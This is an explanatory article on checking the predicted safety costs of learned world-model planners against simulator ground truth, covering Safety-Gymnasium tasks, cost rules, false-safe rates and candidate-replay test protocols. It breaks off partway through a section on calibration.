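# Testing world-model planners against ground truth in constrained simulators

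## What is a world-model planner, and what does it mean to check one against ground truth?

A world-model planner is a control system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences with a learned model. The lecture slides *World Models* (2026) by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Labs develops such planners, trace planning with a model to the optimal control methods of the early 1960s. In classical control, an engineer writes equations for the machine and uses them to compute a good sequence of actions. A world-model planner replaces the equations with a neural network, the world model, which learns from recorded experience how a situation changes after an action. In an interview with James Manyika, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun summarized such a model as "state, action, next state."

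A world-model planner ranks actions by prediction alone, so a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look acceptable. Researchers therefore test these planners in physics simulators, which compute the full state of a robot and its surroundings at every step and can work out from that state whether the robot broke a safety rule. The full state and any violations are the ground truth, which the planner has no access to. Checking a planner against ground truth means comparing what it predicted for a sequence of actions with what the simulator recorded when the robot carried them out.

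A small wheeled robot with a camera must cross a floor to a goal while staying out of several circles painted on the floor. At each time step, the simulator returns a reward, which grows as the robot nears the goal, and a separate constraint cost, which is 1 while the robot's centre is inside a circle and 0 otherwise. A step with a cost above zero is a violation. Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, contains navigation problems of this kind.

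### From camera image to chosen action

The robot's encoder compresses the images and actions so far, hₜ, into a short vector zₜ = e(hₜ), the latent state. The numbers in this vector have no labels. One might track the distance to the nearest circle, or that distance might be spread across forty of them, or be missing. The learned dynamics take zₜ and a proposed action aₜ and predict the next latent state, zₜ₊₁. A cost predictor, trained on costs from the simulator, takes a latent state and estimates the constraint cost that the simulator would return there. A similar network estimates reward. A plan's predicted cost is the sum of the estimated costs along it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use much the same notation in their review, *Towards Safe World Models*, and stress that the latent state need not equal the physical state.

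Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which LeCun favours, train the encoder and predictor together and predict only in latent space, without reconstructing the image. Their training has to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input and prediction becomes trivial.

Planning then runs as a loop:

1. The encoder turns the latest image and the history into a latent state.
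2. The planner samples a few hundred candidate action sequences, each H steps long. H is the planning horizon.
3. The learned dynamics roll each sequence forward, one imagined step after another.
4. The planner scores each sequence by its predicted reward and predicted cost.
5. The robot executes the first action of the winning sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Replanning corrects small errors because a new image replaces the imagined state at every step. It does not correct errors that recur with every new image, such as when the encoder always misses a circle.

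Most of the engineering goes into step 2, since random sequences rarely produce useful plans. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best-scoring tenth or so, and refits the distribution's mean and spread to those. After a few rounds, the distribution narrows around good plans, and the robot typically executes the first action of the mean sequence. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) adds random noise to the previous plan to produce many variants. It then averages the variants, weighting each by exp(S/λ), where S is the variant's score and a smaller λ favors the best variants more strongly.

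Averaging good plans can produce an unsafe one. Suppose half of the good plans pass a circle on the left and half on the right. All of them stay out of the circle, but their mean goes through the middle. An implementation can avoid this by executing the best single sample, or by scoring the mean before using it. In a test, the predicted cost must be for the plan that the robot executed.

In this example, the robot has four candidate plans, and the figures are invented. Each plan's true cost is what the simulator would record if the robot carried it out in full.

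| Plan | Predicted return | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across a circle | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Through a gap between two circles | 9.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Close round the edge of a circle | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Wide detour | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that accepts only plans with a predicted cost of zero chooses the route close to the edge, and the robot spends three steps inside the circle. This is a false-safe prediction, because the model predicted that the plan would satisfy the constraint, but the plan violated it on execution. The prediction for the route through the gap is false-unsafe, because the model predicted a violation, but the route was actually the best plan that satisfied the constraint. False-unsafe predictions never appear in a log of violations, because the robot does not take the routes that its planner rejects. A tester can find them only by restoring the simulator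 to the same starting state and executing the rejected plans as well. Requiring a safety margin, an extra distance from every circle, might have ruled out the edge route, but the planner would still have rejected the route through the gap.

### What "expected cost at most d" allows

The planner in the table followed a strict rule, with no predicted violation at all. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a looser one, the constrained Markov decision process. It asks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

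maximise E[r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r is reward, c is constraint cost, T is the length of an episode, E is the average over everything random in the policy and the environment, and d is a budget.

If d is 5, a robot that spends exactly five steps inside circles on every trip satisfies the constraint on average cost. So does a robot that stays clear on 95 trips out of 100 and spends 100 steps in a circle on each of the other five, which for many purposes is much worse. A "never violate" rule requires zero cost on every trip, so both robots fail it. The two rules are equivalent only when d = 0, because costs cannot be negative, so if the average is zero, the probability of a violation is also zero.

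The planner can compute this average only over imagined trips, so it may stay within the budget in the world model but exceed it in the simulator. Some planners enforce the constraint by discarding every candidate whose predicted cost is over the budget. Others subtract a multiple of the predicted cost from the predicted return, so they may choose a plan that violates the constraint if its predicted return is high enough. With the table's figures and a multiplier of 0.1, the straight plan wins with a score of 9.4, and the robot drives through the circle exactly as predicted. A violation in the log therefore doesn't by itself show that the prediction was wrong.

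### Where predicted and true safety part

The encoder can lose information. If the paint is faint, or a box hides the circle for a moment, the latent state may no longer contain the circle, and the planner then plans as if the floor were clear. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action. An encoder that keeps enough information for the task may therefore lose information needed to satisfy the constraint. This matters for JEPA models because they discard some detail by design.

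Some evidence suggests that the loss depends on how the training data was collected. Tech Times (2026) described a preprint by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero that used images of a simulated two-joint arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the learned representation recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. When the data came from a policy already heading for a goal, R² never rose above 0.5. A robot that has learned to avoid circles probably collects similarly uneven data, with few images from inside a circle or at its edge.

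The learned dynamics can be wrong about motion. If they underestimate how far the wheels slide in a turn by one centimetre a step, a 15-step rollout can end 15 centimetres from the true position, which is enough to turn a predicted near miss into an actual violation. The cost predictor can fail even when the latent state is accurate. Violations are often rare in recorded data, and if one step in a hundred is a violation, a predictor that always outputs zero is right 99 per cent of the time but never detects a violation.

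Search makes these errors matter more than their averages suggest. The planner picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of sequences, and a sequence can score well because the model is too optimistic about it. Wang and colleagues list this exploitation of unsupported predictions as a separate failure mechanism. So accuracy on randomly chosen plans is a poor guide to accuracy on the plan the robot executes.

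A team led by Lucas Maes of the Montreal institute Mila reported a similar result for task success in another preprint that Tech Times covered. On Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes an object to a target position, one model succeeded about 51 per cent of the time under normal conditions. This fell to about 12 per cent when the researchers changed the agent's colour and about 6 per cent when they changed the background colour. The prediction errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily. No independent group had replicated the figures when the article appeared, and they measure success at reaching the target rather than obeying a constraint.

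In all of these cases, the simulator can return a cost where the planner predicted none, which shows that there was an error but not which part was at fault. Wang and colleagues add that execution can also go wrong, since a robot that brakes late may enter a circle even though every prediction about the plan was sound.

Comparing predicted cost with true cost can't reveal a hazard that nobody specified. Suppose a power cable runs across the floor and the robot tears it out on the way to the goal. The safety rule covers only circles, so the simulator returns a cost of 0, and the cost predictor, which learned from the same rule, also predicts 0. The world model may even have predicted the broken cable correctly, but the planner's score didn't depend on it. The problem is a missing specification, which better prediction can't fix. Once someone thinks of cables, a tester can add a rule for them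 to the simulator, and the comparison will catch the next torn cable.

### LeCun's guardrail costs

LeCun has proposed for several years that AI agents should get their safety from this kind of planning, which depends on the predictions being right. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he gave the agent a cost module with two parts, which Meta, his employer at the time, described in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and covers immediate harm, such as damage to the agent or a breach of a fixed behavioural rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) defined guardrail objectives as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and in slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) asked for systems that are controllable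 and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning".

LeCun's proposal has stayed largely the same since he left Meta. In December 2025, the podcast episode The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025) presented AMI Labs as a builder of world models that predict in an abstract representation space. LeCun's slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown show a rollout with guardrail costs along the way and a task cost at the final state, which is the loop described above in different terms. At the lecture, as Brown University (2026) reported, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences is a very bad way to act and that "it might be dangerous". AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), and its target uses include robotics and industrial control.

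The claim has two parts that can be tested separately in a simulator. The first is that the search will respect the guardrails. The Brown slides describe a search for actions "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a hard constraint, whereas the MIT slides have the agent minimise task and guardrail objectives together, which suggests a penalty that a large enough task gain could outweigh. The second is that a guardrail satisfied in the model is also satisfied in the world. Making the cost immutable prevents later training from weakening it, but its input is a learned latent state. The wheeled robot could have a permanent rule against entering circles and still enter one, because its encoder had left the circle out of the latent state. The designer also has to connect the rule to a vector of unlabelled numbers, usually through a learned predictor, which can make errors of its own.

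*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes the architecture's intrinsic cost module. Its author accepts that the architecture may lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves the hard technical problem of what to put in that module. The problem hardly arises for a robot and painted circles, but the designer of a household robot would have to write down in advance everything that counts as harm.

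LeCun's nearest published answer addresses a milder version of the objection. In *Learning Abstractions*, Manyika suggested to him that searching for a plan presupposes an objective function, and that people doing science may not have one. LeCun replied that this was no limit, and that a system should adjust its model when a prediction turns out wrong. He added that future systems should also be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. He was talking about scientific curiosity, so it would be unfair to treat this as his full view on safety, but as an answer to the essay it covers only errors of prediction. In the Brown slides, similarly, reinforcement learning should "adjust the world model or the critic" when a plan does not yield the predicted outcome. The slides do not list the hard-wired cost among the things to adjust. If the designers left the cable out of the cost, the robot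 could tear out one cable after another without triggering any correction, because each outcome would match its prediction.

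## What do constrained simulators record, and what do they leave out?

The constraint cost in the circle example came from a hand-written rule that returned 1 while the robot's centre was inside a circle. If the rule had used the position of the wheels instead, the route close around the edge would have had a higher constraint cost, and a planner with the same predictions would have scored worse.

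### Reward and cost as separate numbers

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, returns reward and cost as separate numbers instead of subtracting a penalty for danger from the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to do dangerous things, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. They also expected costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards, since a rule against striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

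At every step, Safety Gym returns a cost for each kind of hazard that has an active rule, plus an aggregate cost. By default, each individual cost is 0 or 1. The aggregate is either the sum of the individual costs or a binary value that is 1 if any of them is above zero and 0 otherwise. The designer, rather than the simulator, sets the limit on the total.

Ray and colleagues also checked that the tasks put reward and safety in conflict. They scaled the scores so that PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored the costs, got 1.0 for both return and constraint violation. A variant that adjusts a cost penalty during training had an average violation score of 0.026 over 18 environments, but its return fell to 0.24.

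### The robots, tasks and hazards of Safety-Gymnasium

The software library that connected Safety Gym to its physics engine, MuJoCo, lost support after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023) rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo and kept three of its robots. Point moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls in each leg. *Safety-Gymnasium* also added a racing car, a four-legged "ant", and versions in which several agents each control part of one body.

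In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, and the simulator then places a new target elsewhere. In Push it must move a box to the target, and in Button it must press whichever button is lit. Circle rewards the robot for moving around a large ring, Run for crossing to the far side of the map, and Velocity for moving fast. Designers combine these tasks with the following elements, any of which can carry a cost.

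| Element | What it is | What costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the floor with no physical body | Being inside the circle |
| Vase | Small block that the robot can move | Touching it or setting it in motion |
| Pillar | Rigid, fixed cylinder | Touching it |
| Gremlin | Moving object | Touching it |
| Button | Fixed button on the floor | Pressing the wrong one |
| Sigwall | Boundary that the robot can drive through | Crossing it outward |
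| Speed limit | Cap on the robot's speed | Exceeding it |

The button rule has an exception, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation. After the robot presses the right button, all buttons disappear from its observation for a short period, and touching any of them adds no cost until a ten-step timer runs out. A world model that hadn't learned about the timer could predict the robot's motion perfectly and still get the cost wrong during those ten steps.

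### What one step returns

Each time the robot acts, the simulator returns six values, which Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page lists in this order:

1. the observation, which is what the robot's sensors read after the action;
2. the reward;
3. the cost, a single number;
4. `terminated`, which is true if the task itself has ended the episode;
5. `truncated`, which is true if the episode has run out of time;
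6. `info`, a dictionary with further details, including the entries for each kind of hazard, such as `cost_hazards`.

Safety Gym returned four values at each step and put the costs inside `info`. Returning the cost as a separate value makes it harder for a researcher to overlook.

In the Goal tasks an episode runs for 1,000 steps, because reaching a target only produces the next one. Ji and colleagues report their results at the usual cost limit of 25 per episode. Each violating step adds 1 to the cost, so the robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its time inside circles and still comply. On PointGoal1, PPO without any constraint averaged about 1.9 times the limit, or 48 violating steps per episode. TRPO-Lagrangian, another algorithm that adjusts a cost penalty as it learns, averaged 0.91 times the limit with 72 per cent of PPO's reward. It therefore complied, although its robot still spent some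 23 steps per episode in a circle. Papers that use this benchmark usually mean this kind of compliance by "constraint satisfied", which is much weaker than the "never violate" rule.

PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 differ in their rules as well as their difficulty. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, PointGoal1 has eight hazards and one vase, and hitting the vase has no cost. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases, and hitting a vase does incur a cost. The simulator scatters objects over a square 3 units wide in PointGoal1 and 4 units wide in PointGoal2, so PointGoal2 has fewer hazards per unit of floor area (0.63 against 0.89). Most of its extra difficulty comes from the vases.

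PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 give the robot observations of the same size, so a planner trained on PointGoal1 can run in PointGoal2 without modification. But its cost predictor has learned that vases are harmless, so any plan that hits a vase would be a false-safe prediction caused by the change of rule between training and test. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* page lists separate costs for contact and for the vase's velocity, so the vase cost in PointGoal2 can continue after the robot has driven on, for as long as the vase keeps sliding. A planner that considers only the robot's future position would miss the cost at those steps.

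### One episode by hand

This example uses the real rules of PointGoal1, but the other numbers are invented. The robot starts an episode with the edge of the target 1.5 metres straight ahead. A circle with a radius of 30 centimetres lies across the path, and the robot drives 3 centimetres per step.

For each of the first 20 steps, the simulator returns a cost of 0 and a reward of 0.03, the distance gained in metres. At step 21 the robot's centre is 1.5 centimetres inside the circle. The reward is still 0.03, the cost is 1, `cost_hazards` is 1, and `terminated` and `truncated` are both false. This continues through step 40, after which the robot is out on the other side. At step 50 it enters the target and collects a bonus, and the simulator places a new target. The robot avoids every circle for the remaining 950 steps, and the episode ends with a total cost of 20.

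The reward formula made crossing the circle attractive. The reward at each step is rₜ = β(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ), where D is the distance to the target and β is a scaling constant, here 1. Over n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving β(D₀ − Dₙ). A detour to the target therefore earns the same total distance reward as the straight line, but it takes longer, which leaves time for fewer targets in an episode of fixed length. A planner with a 15-step horizon scores the detour lower straight away, because the detour covers less of the distance within those steps.

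In another episode, the robot steers round every circle but turns too tightly ten times. On each of these turns, it spends two steps 1 centimetre inside a circle's edge.

| | One long intrusion | Ten brief ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steps inside a circle | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost at 1 per step | 20 | 20 |
| Number of intrusions | 1 | 10 |
| Longest intrusion | 20 steps | 2 steps |
| Greatest depth past the edge | 28.5 cm | 1 cm |
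| Total cost if it grows with depth | 3.0 | 0.2 |

An episode in which the robot drives through the middle of a circle and one in which it makes ten grazes of 1 centimetre can have the same total cost, below the limit of 25, so a results table that reports only totals would show no difference between them. Their causes are probably different. In the first episode, the world model's latent state may never have included the circle, or the planner may have chosen the route despite the predicted cost. The ten grazes look more like a small, repeated error in the predicted motion. To tell these causes apart, the tester needs the cost at every step and ideally the robot's position too.

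The last row of the table uses a formula from the Safety-Gymnasium documentation, which multiplies a constant by the robot's depth inside the hazard circle (the radius minus the robot's distance from the centre). Safety Gym's source file *engine.py* has a switch, on by default, that turns every cost into 0 or 1. The published averages suggest that Ji and colleagues also counted 1 per step. If the cost grew with depth and the constant were 1, the robot would have to sit at the centre of a 30-centimetre circle for about 160 steps to reach PPO's average of 48, which seems unlikely for a robot chasing targets. A tester should still check which rule their own installation uses, because with a cost limit of 25, a robot could spend 83 steps at the centre of a circle under the depth formula with a constant of 1, but only 25 steps if each step counts as 1.

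Some researchers think a sum is the wrong summary. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) point out that a budget suits quantities such as fuel or total exposure, whereas many limits on a machine apply at each moment. In their method, each violation lowers the probability that the task continues, so later rewards count for less. If each violating step multiplies the weight of later rewards by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9, the robot that crossed the circle in steps 21 to 40 earns the equivalent of about 158 full-weight steps out of 1,000. A robot with ten grazes spread evenly over the episode earns about 476.

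But the gap comes mostly from timing. If the long intrusion had happened in the last 20 steps, the total would have been 988, and the robot that drove through the circle would have been far ahead. This kind of weighting might work well for training a policy, but for diagnosis it has the same weakness as the sum, because it combines the order and length of the intrusions into one number.

### What other simulators count as a violation

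What counts as a violation depends on the robot. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) stays close to Safety Gym but uses another physics engine, PyBullet, and four different robots: a ball, a car, a drone and an ant. Each robot has four tasks, which makes 16 environments. In the Reach task, some obstacles are solid and others let the robot pass through, and both kinds carry a cost. In Gather, the robot collects apples and incurs a cost for touching a bomb. These costs are rare, and an algorithm that did best in 10 of the 16 environments was weaker in Gather. Cost predictors may have the same problem, because they also learn from whatever violations the data contains.

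Gronauer measured safety only at the end of training, because a policy trained in simulation has to be safe by the time it moves to a real robot. Ray and colleagues averaged the cost over all of training, because they expected some robots would have to learn in the real world. The choice is more complicated for a world-model planner, because its cost predictor learns from the violations that occur during training.

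In robot-hand tasks, the rule can apply to the robot's own body. Ji and colleagues include tasks in which one simulated hand throws a ball and another catches it. The cost is 1 whenever a particular forefinger joint bends more than 10 degrees either way, although the joint can reach 20. A stricter version restricts three joints at once. Neither rule covers the ball, so dropping it adds no cost and only lowers the reward, which shrinks with the ball's distance from its goal. Safety-Gymnasium also includes tasks in which a Franka robot arm closes a drawer or picks up an object.

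Simulators for robot arms often have no separate cost. In robosuite, which runs on MuJoCo, the table-wiping task subtracts a penalty from the reward when the arm presses too hard, so the reward combines wiping performance with excessive force. In the cube-lifting task in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, the episode ends if the cube falls off the table. To compare these events with a planner's predictions, a tester first has to write a cost rule, using the forces and positions already in the simulator's state.

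Milosevic and colleagues used force more directly. They simulated a human body with 90 muscles in software called Hyfydy, with limits on walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, joint torque and muscle use. Exceeding a limit indicates that the gait is getting worse, but not necessarily that anything has broken or that the body has fallen.

Driving simulators start from traffic rules. SafeBench runs on the open-source simulator CARLA and puts a car into deliberately dangerous scenes. Wang and colleagues give it as their example of an evaluation of action and control. It records collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and distance driven off the road. Lane invasions and harsh acceleration go into a separate group of measures for driving etiquette.

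nuPlan, from the self-driving company Motional, starts from recordings of real drives and lets the planner take over the recorded car. It looks for collisions, but only those that are the planner's fault, and for departures from the drivable area. It also measures clearance as time to collision: the number of seconds until the car would hit something if everyone kept their present speed and direction.

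The question of fault arises partly because, in one of nuPlan's modes, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements. If the planner brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind can't react and may run into it. Counting that collision as a violation would blame the planner for a limitation of the simulator, but excluding it requires a rule for assigning fault, and that rule can also be wrong. A planner that predicts physical contact perfectly will therefore disagree with nuPlan's log in some cases, unless the tester takes the fault rule into account.

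### What the log leaves out

Safety-Gymnasium returns six values, none of which is a prediction. The simulator receives a single action, without the plan it came from, the plans that the planner rejected, or the cost that the planner expected. A standard log can record that the robot entered a circle at step 21, but not whether the planner predicted this. The algorithm library that Ji and colleagues released with the suite can plot more than 40 quantities, but the ones they describe, such as the size of the cost penalty and the number of steps per second, concern training. Anyone who wants to pair predictions with outcomes has to save the predictions separately.

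The cost also does not record near misses. It is 0 whether a plan clears a circle by 1 centimetre or by a metre. For a robot with a safety margin, this distance is the most useful thing to log, because a tester who sees it shrink from week to week has warning before the first violation. Safety Gym's code gives direct access to the positions of the robot and every hazard, so a tester can compute the true distance at each step with a few extra lines. Otherwise, only the sensor readings reflect the distance.

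Most comparisons also use the same cost for training and evaluation. Ray and colleagues trained their agents to keep the simulator's cost below a limit and then graded them on that cost. A world-model planner's cost predictor likewise learns from the labels later used to evaluate it. The predictor therefore learns any oddity in the cost rule, such as the button timer, and anything the rule omits, such as the robot tearing out the cable, is missing from both training and evaluation.

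AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, was an early answer to this problem. In its small grid games, the agent learns from a reward it can observe, and a hidden performance function then checks whether it reached the objective safely, as Ray and colleagues describe it. In one game, a box blocks the agent's way to the exit, and if the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can't be moved out again. The agent loses a point of reward for every step, so the shorter route, which leaves the box in the corner, earns slightly more reward than a detour that keeps the box movable. Only the hidden function deducts points for leaving the box in the corner.

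One could object that this test is unfair, because the agent could not have learned that corners matter. It can pass only if its designers gave it some general caution, such as a preference for actions it can undo. Ray and colleagues considered reversibility a poor definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A tester could run a small hidden test in PointGoal1 by logging every contact with the free vase and keeping the log from the planner. The result is predictable, though, because a planner that minimises only the returned cost has no reason to steer round the vase.

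A hidden test is more useful when the planner could have learned what is being tested. The simplest way to do this is to keep the rule the same and hide some of the layouts. Safety Gym rearranges its objects at random before each episode, which stops an agent from memorising a route, but it does not reserve any layouts for testing. Ray and colleagues note that its tools make such a split easy. A planner that does well on reserved layouts has at least learned the rule for circles, not just where circles tended to be.

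In the standard Goal tasks, the sensors give the planner a lot of help. The Point robot receives 60 numbers per step: 12 from motion sensors and 48 from a simulated lidar, a range sensor that covers every direction. The lidar gives 16 readings each for the target, the hazards and the vases. By default, it computes these readings from a list of objects instead of tracing rays, so a vase in front of a hazard doesn't hide the hazard.

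With lidar observations, the robot receives the distance to nearby hazards, already sorted by type, and the cost can be computed almost directly from that distance. Suppose a reading falls linearly from 1 at the hazard's centre to 0 at a distance of 3 metres. The robot is then inside a hazard circle with a radius of 30 centimetres exactly when the largest hazard reading is at least 0.9. A cost predictor needs to learn little more than this threshold, so a good score is evidence about the learned dynamics and the search, but hardly any evidence about whether the encoder could recognise a hazard in a camera image. Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks remove this shortcut by giving the robot images, with or without depth information.

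Hazards that are only marked zones create a different problem, because entering one doesn't change the robot's motion. A world model that predicts motion well will predict that a robot stops when it hits a pillar, but a model that learned only to predict motion could leave painted circles out of its latent state and be no less accurate. This is an acute version of the concern that JEPA models discard detail, and whether it shows up in a test may depend on which kind of hazard the tester chose. Bullet-Safety-Gym's Reach task would be a good place to test for it, since it has solid and penetrable obstacles in the same scene. If a planner produced more false-safe predictions for the penetrable ones, that would suggest that its model tracks hazards mainly through their effect on motion.

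Simulators also record solid objects imperfectly, because the physics engine only approximates contact. MuJoCo uses soft contacts, which let objects sink slightly into each other. According to a comment in *engine.py*, vases sink into the floor by an amount that is hard to calculate and changes with time. The code therefore counts a vase as displaced only if it has moved more than 1 millimetre, and as moving only if its speed is above a tenth of a millimetre per second. The same file caps the reward as a "last resort against physics errors causing magnitude spikes".

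Timing adds another approximation. By default, each step in Safety Gym covers ten smaller physics steps, but the robot gets one cost for all ten. Depending on when the code checks for contact, a very brief touch could go unrecorded. If a planner correctly predicts such a touch and the log shows a cost of 0, the comparison will wrongly count the prediction as false-unsafe. Errors of this size hardly matter when the robot drives through the middle of a circle, but they do for grazes, where the difference between a violation and a safe pass is smaller than the tolerance of the label. A careful tester would set those cases aside or at least count them separately.

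Ji and colleagues name two limits that more logging would not remove. Their constraints leave out some aspects of safety, such as considerations about people who work alongside a robot, and results from the suite may not transfer to complex real-world applications. Wang and colleagues note an advantage of simulators built on physics engines, which can come with explicit assumptions about where they are valid. Learned simulators rely instead on their training data and on the hope that it generalises.

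## How can a planner's predicted cost be compared with the true outcome?

To check a planner's predictions, the tester has to save them and make the robot carry out each plan in full, which a replanning robot never does in normal operation.

Suppose that at step 18 the wheeled robot chooses a 15-step plan that passes close to a circle, with a predicted cost of 0. It executes only the first action, then takes a new image and chooses a new plan, and it repeats this at every step. The log therefore records the true outcome of only the first step of each plan. If the circle was nearer than the model predicted, later plans may have steered the robot away in time. The log then contains no violation, although the plan from step 18 would have put the robot inside the circle for three steps. A tester who compared that plan's predicted cost with the log would count a false-safe prediction as correct.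 The tester could also count a correct prediction as wrong, if the plan from step 18 was safe but a later one led into the circle.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) make a similar complaint about benchmarks for latent world models. Most of these benchmarks report success over whole episodes with replanning, which does not show how often a single search ends in a bad plan.

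Some planners add a learned estimate of the return after the plan ends, which allows a looser comparison between the predicted return and the return the robot actually receives. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) makes this comparison in PointGoal1, where every planner overestimated the return by about 2. The gap is hard to interpret because the learned estimate is biased upward by design and the return received depends on what the robot did later.

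### Replaying every candidate

A paired-candidate test gets the missing outcomes by replay from a saved state:

1. Run the planner in the simulator and pause at a replanning step, before the robot moves.
2. Save the simulator's full state, along with the images and actions that the encoder has received so far.
3. Run the planner's search. Log every candidate plan with its predicted cost and its predicted safety margin, which is the smallest distance from a violation that the model predicts anywhere along the plan. Mark the plan that the planner selected, and log the search budget: the number of samples, the number of refitting rounds and the planning horizon.
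4. Restore the saved state and execute one candidate from start to finish without replanning. Record the true cost at every step and the smallest true distance to a hazard.
5. Repeat step 4 for every other candidate.
6. If the simulator is stochastic, execute each candidate several times with different random seeds and record the share of runs that contain a violation.
7. Repeat the procedure from other start states, ideally one per episode.

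Step 2 requires more than the robot's position and velocity. In PointGoal1, the state also includes any vase that is still sliding, the previous distance to the target (used to compute the reward), and the random number generator that will place the next target. In the Button task, it includes the ten-step timer. If the saved copy lacks any of these, the replay can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the world model. A tester can catch most of these omissions by running the same plan twice from the saved state and by comparing the first replayed step with the same step taken by the live robot.

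If the planner executes the mean of the final distribution, the log in step 3 also has to include that plan, because it is usually not one of the samples.

Replaying the plans takes little compute. Testing 50 plans of 15 steps from each of 100 start states requires 75,000 simulator steps. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) executed 115,200 candidate plans to diagnose two versions of one planner on 64 Push-T tasks.

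The choice of start states affects the result more. If the tester picks them at random from ordinary episodes, few will be near a circle, and the test may produce hardly any violations. Picking states near circles gives more violations to study but inflates the overall violation rate, so the tester should report results from those states separately or weight them by how often the robot reaches those states.

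### What the two surveys found

Wang and colleagues recommend a paired-candidate protocol. The tester scores a fixed set of candidate plans from one initial state twice, once in the learned world model and once in an independent high-fidelity simulator or controlled testbed. The reference should be independent because two models with the same error would give matching scores. For small problems, the reference can be an exact calculation of which states are safe. Wang and colleagues accept logged data as a reference only if the tester reports how well the data cover the candidate plans and what causal assumptions the estimate needs.

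They present this as a recommendation, not a standard. They found no established paired-candidate protocol in the studies they examined, and noted that most datasets contain only the trajectory the agent followed.

The benchmarks have a similar gap. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models. Of these, 113 run a policy and measure task success, and 43 score predictions or generated video without executing anything. Only WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena turn predictions into actions and execute them. The survey defines such benchmarks as scoring the resulting task success, so a robot that drove through a circle on its way to the target would pass.

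The survey counts only benchmarks, so it leaves out tests built for a single paper. One such test, from *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the recommended protocol. The researchers froze the last batch of plans from a cross-entropy search, drew 128 of them at each start state and executed all 128 in the simulator. They did this on five tasks, with 192 to 314 start states per task. Their cost was the distance to a goal image, so the experiment measured task performance and not safety, but a tester could use the same set-up with a constraint cost.

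Freezing the set of candidate plans means every model is tested on the same plans and outcomes. In a normal run, changing the model also changes which plans are searched and which states are reached, so a higher success rate could come from better scoring or just from a different search. However, a frozen set contains plans from only one search, and it may not include the plans that a new model's own search would find by exploiting that model's errors. A frozen set therefore suits comparisons between models, but measuring a particular planner's violation rate requires plans from that planner's own search.

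### False-safe and false-unsafe rates

In a hypothetical example, a tester saves 100 start states, each from a different episode, and logs 50 plans for each state, including the one the planner selected. The world model predicts that 4,000 of the 5,000 plans are safe.

| | Violates when executed | Stays safe when executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted safe | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |
| Predicted to violate | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
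| Total | 680 | 4,320 | 5,000 |

Of the 4,000 plans the model predicted safe, 80 violate the constraint, a false-safe rate of 2 per cent. Those 80 are also 12 per cent of the 680 plans that violate it, and this figure is called the false-safe rate too. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), which tests world models for web agents, uses the second definition, counting false-safe decisions as a share of the truly unsafe cases. Its test set has 2,400 unsafe cases and 600 safe ones. A model that allowed 240 of the unsafe cases and all of the safe ones would have a false-safe rate of 10 per cent by that definition, but 29 per cent of the actions it allowed would be unsafe.

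Someone deciding whether to trust a plan that the planner has accepted needs to know the share of accepted plans that violate a constraint. The share of violating plans that the model misses is better for comparing models across test sets, because it doesn't depend on how many of the plans were dangerous. The rate of false-unsafe predictions also depends on the denominator. The 400 in the table are 40 per cent of the plans predicted to violate a constraint and 9 per cent of the plans that were actually safe.

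### Calibration by prediction horizon

Some cost predictors output a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a predictor is calibrated if the robot violates the constraint in 10 per cent of the cases where the predictor outputs 10 per cent, and likewise for every other value. The tester can check this by grouping the pairs from a replay by predicted probability and calculating the fraction of violations in each group.

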